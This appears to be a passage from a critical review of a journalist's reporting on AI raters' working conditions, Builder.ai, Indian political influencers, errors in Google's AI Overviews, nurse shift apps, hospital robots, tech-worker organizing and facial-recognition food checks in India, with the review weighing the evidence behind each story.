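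A bigger problem is that the stories and the survey are not fully independent, so some of their agreement comes from the same people speaking twice. Lauzon appears in both the WIRED story and the union's report. So does Krista Pawloski, the Amazon Mechanical Turk worker who opens Bansal's November story.

The survey also gives a more positive picture of the work than the news coverage does. Many respondents liked working from home on flexible hours and wanted to stay if pay improved. About a third reported a disability, and some said they could not manage a conventional job. This makes it more serious that GlobalLogic, according to WIRED, was requiring raters to return to the office, including those with disabilities or caring responsibilities.

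### Whether rushed rating makes AI less reliable

By November, Bansal was asking people what this work had taught them about AI. Her interviewees mentioned bias, unclear instructions, short deadlines and medical questions they were not qualified to judge. Many now warn friends and family about AI and have banned their children from using it, according to SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*.

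These workers know things that users don't, including how little time someone may have had to check an answer. But they are likely to overestimate how often AI is wrong, since their job is to find mistakes and some are paid to provoke them. A story about people who warn their families also can't show how common such people are. One senior rater on Google projects told the union's researchers that "AI is great", but objected to how employers treated raters. A GlobalLogic worker recommended double-checking everything rather than a ban.

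Google disputes that raters have much influence on its models. It told The Guardian that ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That fits the work of Kirn Gill II, who rates search results at Telus and compares the output of two versions of Google's search algorithm. It fits less well with Levario's account of rewriting answers and drafting instructions for training. Even if ratings were used only for measurement, bad ones would still do harm, because Google could release a worse version of a product believing it to be better.

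The harm from a rating error depends on the type of error. If several people rate the same answer, the others will often outvote one tired rater's mistake. But shared errors don't cancel out, and a time limit or a gap in knowledge affects many raters at once. Lauzon described a particularly worrying case, saying that managers told raters who didn't know something to ask Gemini and finish in five minutes, so Gemini was in effect helping to rate its own answers.

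Confident raters can also be wrong. A Cynet rater told the union's researchers that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that some psychiatric drugs cause, and called this "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology concluded in a 2013 guideline that a ginkgo extract probably helps. With a longer time limit, the rater might have found that out, though a specialist would have been a safer choice.

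Workers were complaining about rushed rating before Bansal's stories appeared. In 2023, workers at Appen and Accenture told Bloomberg that they were reviewing answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, very quickly for as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Several US legislators have since argued, in a letter quoted by UCLA Anderson Review, that poor conditions for data workers put the quality of AI systems at risk.

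That is plausible, but interviews can't confirm it. Raters can describe the deadlines, the instructions and what they submitted, and when ten of them describe similar conditions they are probably right. But they seldom learn what happens to a rating afterwards. In a proper test, specialists would redo a sample of tasks without a time limit. Researchers would then compare the new ratings with the originals and check whether models trained on the two sets differ in accuracy. Google is in a much better position than a reporter to run this test.

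## Reporting on AI companies, elections and healthcare work

Bansal's stories about drivers and raters depend mostly on what those workers told her. In her other reporting, she has also relied on former employees, party officials and academics, who can explain how a company or campaign operates, though some have an interest in how it is portrayed.

### Builder.ai and AI washing

In July 2025, Rest of World published Bansal's account of the collapse of Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed startup that made software for customers who might not know how to code. She called it a story of "AI washing", or overstating how much a product or company relies on AI.

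Builder.ai said it used people as well as AI. Vinyarsh's *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the company's general counsel to a critical Financial Times article, appeared beside a description of its approach as "AI, automation and talented humans". That slogan omits the proportions, which matter most here, so a customer could reasonably have imagined that software did most of the work.

After Builder.ai went bankrupt, several news outlets reported that 700 engineers in India had posed as its AI. Former engineers at the company said this was untrue, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, also denied that the company's AI system, Natasha, had little or no automation. BusinessCloud (2025) amended an article that October to reflect his denial.

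These denials don't disprove AI washing, since a company can have real AI and still oversell it. The engineers are more credible than Duggal, who had a reputation to protect, but they were responding to a narrower claim. Determining whether the company oversold its AI would require records of how much of a typical app Natasha produced and how much people wrote by hand.

BusinessCloud reported that after Builder.ai collapsed, around 200 former employees in Britain could not get government redundancy payments because the company had not appointed administrators there and claims required a case number from the administration process.

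### Indian politics on social media

Bansal's two other stories about technology companies and politics in India are not about AI. The first, which Rest of World published in June 2024, was a history of Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter. Koo did well in early 2021, when the Indian government was in a dispute with Twitter over its rules for online platforms, but its user numbers later fell sharply, according to *Microblogging platform Koo shuts shop* (Hussain, 2024). On July 3, weeks after Bansal's story, the founders announced that they would close Koo because talks with possible partners had failed. The subject suited a former startup reporter because politics contributed a good deal to Koo's early growth, and its end was a fairly ordinary business failure.

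The second story, *Social media influencers are India's new election campaigners*, appeared in Context in March 2024, shortly before India's general election. Bansal reported that the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had approached several hundred influencers, some with only a few thousand followers. It offered them interviews with ministers, photo opportunities and themes for posts. Chandni Bhagat, an 18-year-old who made devotional videos for more than 200,000 followers, attended a party meeting in Indore and then published at least five posts promoting the BJP.

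Devang Dave of the BJP's election team told Bansal that the party's message had more credibility "if it comes as a third-party voice". He also said the party did not give influencers material to post. Samyak Jain, a travel influencer who had been to four of the meetings, said they were sessions "where we are told what all to do". Both men may be right if the party suggested subjects and left the wording to the influencers.

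The evidence about hidden payments is more limited, and it concerns the BJP's opponents. One unnamed creator said several opposition parties had asked for posts attacking the BJP before a state election and had asked the creator not to label them as paid. The creator made five, for about $180 each. Bansal also reported that the governing party in Telangana had hired about 250 influencers for a state election. The party lost, but that is weak evidence about whether the posts helped.

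The story's figure for voters aged 18 to 29 is probably wrong. Context put it at more than 20 million, which would be about 2% of an electorate of 969 million. The figure most likely refers to young people newly added to the voter rolls.

### Responsibility for a false AI summary

Bansal addressed AI policy most directly in September 2025, after the killing of the American commentator Charlie Kirk. Google's AI Overviews had repeated an unverified claim that Kirk had been on a Ukrainian hit list and, in answer to another query, misidentified someone as a possible suspect. In *What Does It Take To Moderate AI Overviews?*, Bansal (2025) asked why this happens and who should be responsible.

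An AI Overview can go wrong at several steps. The system first turns the user's question into one or more searches. One of Google's raters told Bansal that these searches are sometimes "entirely off topic". The system then retrieves pages, and during breaking news those pages may contain rumors. Finally, a language model writes the summary. Chirag Shah, who studies search at the University of Washington, said the model's knowledge stops weeks or months earlier, so it can misread the retrieved pages.

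The same rater said that the answers had improved but were still wrong 25% of the time. This is one person's estimate, more than a year old, and based on cases that may be harder than ordinary searches. Another rater described "consensus" meetings, sometimes lasting days, in which raters reconcile their judgments of a case. The meetings should catch careless mistakes, but tired raters may give in to whoever argues longest.

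The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Google had sent the European Commission a risk assessment before it launched AI Overviews in eight member states, and the Commission was still reviewing it when Bansal wrote. Raziye Buse Çetin of AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, argued that Google's duties cover AI Overviews and that the AI Act could add duties for Gemini, the model behind them. A group of German media and digital organizations had just filed a complaint alleging that AI Overviews spread errors and took readers away from independent news sites.

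The American experts based their arguments on free speech. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Bansal that the First Amendment protects even false statements, that defamation law already covers some of the harm, and that a summary is only as reliable as its sources. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said US policy generally does not hold AI companies liable for mixing other people's speech, even when it is inaccurate.

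Purnell's point is strongest when a summary accurately repeats a source's mistake, and much weaker when the AI invents a claim, because no other speaker is responsible for it. A Minnesota solar company had already sued Google for defamation after an AI Overview falsely said the company faced a lawsuit. Such a case could do more to define Google's responsibility in the United States than a general debate about misinformation.

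Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, proposed turning the summaries off for volatile news, or requiring several reliable sources to agree and attaching a dated citation to each claim. Requiring agreement would have helped less in the Kirk case than it seems, because police were correcting their own statements and several reliable outlets could have repeated the same early error. Turning the summaries off is cruder but safer, if Google can recognize breaking news quickly enough. Bansal's story does not include a response from Google.

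### How nurses bid for shifts

Most of Bansal's 2026 stories appeared in Proof News, a nonprofit newsroom that relaunched that year and investigates AI's social impacts. Its reporters start with a hypothesis and publish the limitations of their work in an "ingredients label". Bansal covered six subjects there between June and October. The June stories probably overlapped with her Omidyar Network residency, but they do not credit it.

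The first, *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, came out on June 3. In it, Bansal interviewed Katie Wells of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of how AI companies use their power, about the findings of a report Wells wrote with two colleagues. Bansal asked how the apps affect nurses and patients, and ended by inviting nurses to contact her for further reporting. Proof asked the app companies to comment on the report, and none responded.

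A nurse joins an app such as Clipboard Health or ShiftKey by uploading her documents, without an interview. She then looks through open shifts at nearby hospitals, nursing homes or prisons. On some apps, nurses bid against one another by naming the pay they would accept, and a lower bid can win the shift. Other apps show a rate that the nurse cannot negotiate. Wells, Pinto and Ustek Spilda report that on many platforms the software sets the pay, picks the worker, records her hours and produces performance scores. Those scores affect which shifts she sees and what they pay. Turning down or canceling shifts can lower her standing, much as a beautician at Urban Company could lose her account for refusing jobs.

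Many apps ban extremely low bids, but Wells told Bansal that she did not know whether the hospital or the app company sets the minimum. This matters because the auction is mainly a new way for hospitals to bargain if they set the minimum, but if the app companies set it, they have considerable control over wages while describing themselves as a technology service.

Dynamic pricing can also raise pay. An administrator at Mercy, a large hospital system, said it let Mercy offer the most money where the need was greatest. Another administrator said that without such a tool, the hospital would probably raise pay for everyone who picked up a shift. If a hospital needs ten nurses and cannot fill two of the shifts, raising pay by $5 an hour for all ten would cost $50 an hour. Raising it only for the two hard-to-fill shifts would cost $10, but the other eight nurses would miss out on the raise.

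Wells and colleagues also suggest that companies could use personal data, such as a history of payday loans, to guess the lowest wage someone would take. This example is about what employers in general can do and is not evidence that nursing apps do it.

Wells told Bansal she was "guessing" that patient care would suffer, and pointed to studies that found more deaths and falls in nursing homes without unions. Those studies compare different kinds of permanent workplace, so they cannot show what happens when a nurse arrives for one shift. Her worry is still reasonable, because she described nurses who start without an orientation and do not know where the supply closet is.

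The policy dispute is over whether these companies are staffing agencies. The companies want states to treat them as "healthcare worker platforms" under separate rules, which Wells compares with Uber's successful argument that it was not a taxi company. According to Proof's introduction to the interview, the apps have lobbied at least 17 statehouses since 2022. Wells and colleagues report more carefully that bills of this kind had been drafted, proposed or passed in at least 17 states, and that five companies had lobbied for such bills in multiple states. Most of the bills were still pending or had been withdrawn, and New York had refused to treat the platforms differently. The researchers acknowledge that many nurses want more flexibility and that the older staffing agencies also have flaws.

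### Robots that needed minders

Six days later, Proof News published Bansal's *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, about Moxi, a 300-pound robot that carries supplies, medication and blood samples around hospitals. The story centers on two hospitals near Seattle run by MultiCare. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse, said the robot got lost, struggled with elevators and eventually needed a human handler. Nurses stopped trusting it with blood samples because a late one meant drawing more blood from a critically ill patient, and one nurse said they mostly used it to send candy to other floors.

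Some of these nurses had reason to dislike the robot, which arrived while they were negotiating for more staff. But managers supported the nurses' main point when Tacoma General dropped Moxi in August 2025, telling staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive".

Moxi's record elsewhere is harder to judge. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, says that nearly 100 of the robots have completed more than 1.3 million tasks. Proof contacted 14 hospitals that had used them. Five confirmed that they still did, and the other nine did not reply. A researcher found that all 19 Reddit users who described working with Moxi disliked it, but people who like a delivery robot rarely post about it.

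Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, said the MultiCare pilots helped the company improve how the robot uses elevators. The pilots began in 2023, so they are a poor guide to what the company's next model can do. Diligent's sale also suggests financial trouble, since the company had raised more than $100 million and Serve Robotics bought it in January 2026 for $29 million.

Bansal and Rebecca Plevin found a similar pattern among security robots in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published jointly with Proof in August. Proof identified at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Cancellations may look more common than they are because the reporters worked partly from news articles, which seldom cover renewals.

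### Tech workers as a source of training data

Bansal's June story as a Tech Policy Press fellow, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (2026), covered better-paid workers. It reported that in May 2026, Meta employees in at least five US offices put up flyers against a program that records staff computer use to train AI, and that more than 1,600 signed a petition. Meta did not respond to Bansal, but it had already explained the program to Reuters. News Times' *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026) quotes the company's statement that AI agents that use computers need real examples of mouse movements, clicks and menus.

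Meta's explanation makes technical sense but doesn't address consent. Meta could get the same kind of data from volunteers or paid testers. In June, the company said employees could pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, which still leaves the recording on for most of the day. Some staff also told Bansal that Meta had moved them to a team where they labeled data for its AI model, work similar to that of Google's raters.

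At Oracle, more than 600 laid-off workers signed a letter asking for better severance. They claimed the company had used them to train AI systems before laying them off. Oracle told them it would accept only individual letters, but those did not win them better severance. At Alphabet, union members wanted the company to offer voluntary exit packages before any forced layoffs. Neither Oracle nor Alphabet responded to Bansal. Google DeepMind workers in the UK had voted to unionize over the military use of AI.

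Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' collective action at Columbia, told Bansal that layoffs since late 2022 had made these workers feel much less secure than in earlier waves of organizing. Bansal put layoffs since the start of 2025 at close to 400,000, which helps explain the anxiety, but that total includes people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Her interviewees were mostly organizers or people in touch with them, and private-sector union membership in tech was still just under 6%.

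Mazo suggested laws to protect workers from being replaced by automation and to prevent military uses of AI. She also proposed giving elected worker representatives seats on company boards, as large German companies do. Board seats would suit such varied complaints better than a separate law for each, but workers with only a minority of seats could not stop a program like Meta's.

### Automated decisions about jobs and food

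Bansal returned to the Meta petition in a July article for Proof News, and in October she wrote about job applicants rejected with the help of AI. According to the Proof News summary, applicants know little about how the screening tools work, and a lawsuit could reveal more.

In August, Bansal returned to facial recognition in India with "No Face Match, No Food". Pregnant women, new mothers and children there must pass a face scan to receive food benefits, and many scans fail. Decode had already investigated the system. It reported in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, a summary published by 1619 Education, that the app often fails to match a live image with a photo taken years earlier for Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Pregnancy, aging and illness can change a face. Decode found that authentication failures had kept nearly half of eligible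 people from getting their rations.

Decode also found that the app relies on Google's ML Kit, a tool for detecting faces. Like the audit in Bansal's Uber story, this finding is about detecting faces rather than matching them. An app can reasonably use such a tool to check that a face is in the frame, so it matters which software then compares the faces. The local workers who hand out the food often know the recipients, so letting them override a failed scan would be a simple remedy, but it would also allow some of the fraud that the scans were presumably meant to prevent.
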